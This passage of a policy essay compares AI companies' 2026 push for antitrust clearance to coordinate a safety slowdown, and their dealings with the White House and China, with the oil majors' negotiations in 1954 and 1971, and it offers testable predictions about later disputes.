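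The government was unsympathetic. Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and said that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give them an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for regulation and exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the administration was calling their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360 also reported there that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

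On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House that covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Lawyers and commentators mostly doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says existing law already gives the companies several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection. Most of the experts who answered the question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption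 but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators.

In January 1971 the Justice Department read drafts of the oil companies' plan to bargain jointly with OPEC and cleared it within days. Washington wanted the companies to succeed in standing up to foreign governments. The AI companies had no joint plan to show, and in the autumn of 2026 an American antitrust official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). A slowdown would also burden the companies' own American customers, and the president did not want one.

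Even a letter like the 1971 one might not have protected the AI companies very well. The Justice Department would have stated only that it did not intend to sue them, and subscribers could still have sued. This may be why companies worried about private lawsuits would have preferred an exemption from Congress.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would slow every American developer at once. The law would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company, and it would limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already let in such evaluators voluntarily. A law would solve the antitrust problem, because companies obeying the same law would not need an agreement with one another.

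### Talks with China

The companies had also been commenting on diplomacy with China. Around the time of the US-China summit in May, OpenAI suggested an international body on AI that might include China. OpenAI gave up very little by doing so, which makes the suggestion weak evidence about whether the company was following the American government or pursuing its own policy.

Amodei was more cautious. In September he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies were ahead of China's. If American developers led by nine months, for example, they could slow down by nine months in total before a Chinese laboratory overtook them. In his November essay he wanted the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it had announced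 during a Chinese state visit in September.

Export controls help Anthropic's business by holding back its Chinese competitors. They also follow from Amodei's argument, since a longer lead would give American companies more time to slow down. An outsider cannot tell which reason matters more to him, and a company that gains from a policy would probably support it even if nobody in Washington asked.

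American AI companies have much less direct influence over these talks than the oil companies had over price negotiations. In 1971 oil executives negotiated prices in Tehran themselves, and the American envoy only partly understood their strategy. The AI companies have made proposals, but the hotline was an agreement between governments. The AI companies are more like CFP, which encouraged French ministers to take Britain's and America's place in Iraq, while the ministers made the decisions.

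### What to expect in later disputes

If a government wants an AI company to serve some customers or countries before others, the company will probably ask for a written order. Sir Eric Drake of BP asked for one at Chequers because he wanted ministers to take responsibility for any country that went short. Anthropic's behaviour over Fable 5 gives this prediction some support, since the company kept the model running after a telephone call and withdrew it when a letter came. But that dispute was about security, not a shortage, and Anthropic ended up treating all its customers alike. BP also showed that a company may do quietly what it refuses to do openly. The prediction would be wrong if a company short of computing power put its foreign customers last because of an official's spoken request.

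AI companies will usually obey an order that has the force of law and argue about it afterwards, but they will sometimes refuse a demand that the government makes as a customer. Conoco obeyed a presidential ban, while Chevron and Texaco turned down an offer for their shares. Anthropic both obeyed an order and refused a customer demand within four months. However, all the AI evidence comes from Anthropic, which had already taken a public position on each issue. The difference between how companies respond to orders and to customer demands may also shrink if the appeals court's September ruling stands, because other companies could decide that refusing the Pentagon's terms is too expensive. A developer that kept serving foreign users after receiving a written export order would disprove the first half of the prediction. The second half would look wrong if several companies gave up limits they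 had publicly defended as soon as the Pentagon threatened to label them a supply chain risk.

Competitors will get antitrust clearance only for something the government already wants. The oil majors got it for the Iranian consortium in 1954 and the OPEC talks in 1971, when the State Department wanted them to act together. In 2026 the AI companies got no waiver for a slowdown that Trump opposed, but he welcomed an accord signed by six of them. The evidence is still limited, because the companies never gave officials a detailed plan to reject. The prediction would be wrong if the Justice Department cleared a joint slowdown while the president still opposed one.

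A joint slowdown that isn't required by law will probably break down first among the companies with the most to lose from it. In 1971 the small producers in Libya feared that the majors would sacrifice them to protect larger fields in the Gulf, and the common front failed even though the companies had agreed to share their losses. In AI, companies trying to catch up have more to lose from a slowdown than the leader does. The four executives have so far agreed only on a direction, and Altman and Amodei differed almost immediately about whether they needed a waiver. Musk, however, joined within an hour despite his long feud with some of the others. The prediction would be wrong if a company that was behind held back a finished model for several months under a voluntary agreement while a competitor outside the agreement was winning its customers.

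If the United States and China negotiate limits on AI, American officials will depend on the companies for technical facts, and the terms will tend to suit the leading developers. British officials relied on BP and Shell in this way for years and often adopted their position. Amodei has already published an outline of domestic legislation, and he wants any deal with China to leave export controls in place. But American officials can test models themselves and ask rival companies to check one another's claims, so they are less dependent than the British were. An agreement that was based on the government's own measurements and that the leading developers publicly opposed would be strong evidence against this prediction.
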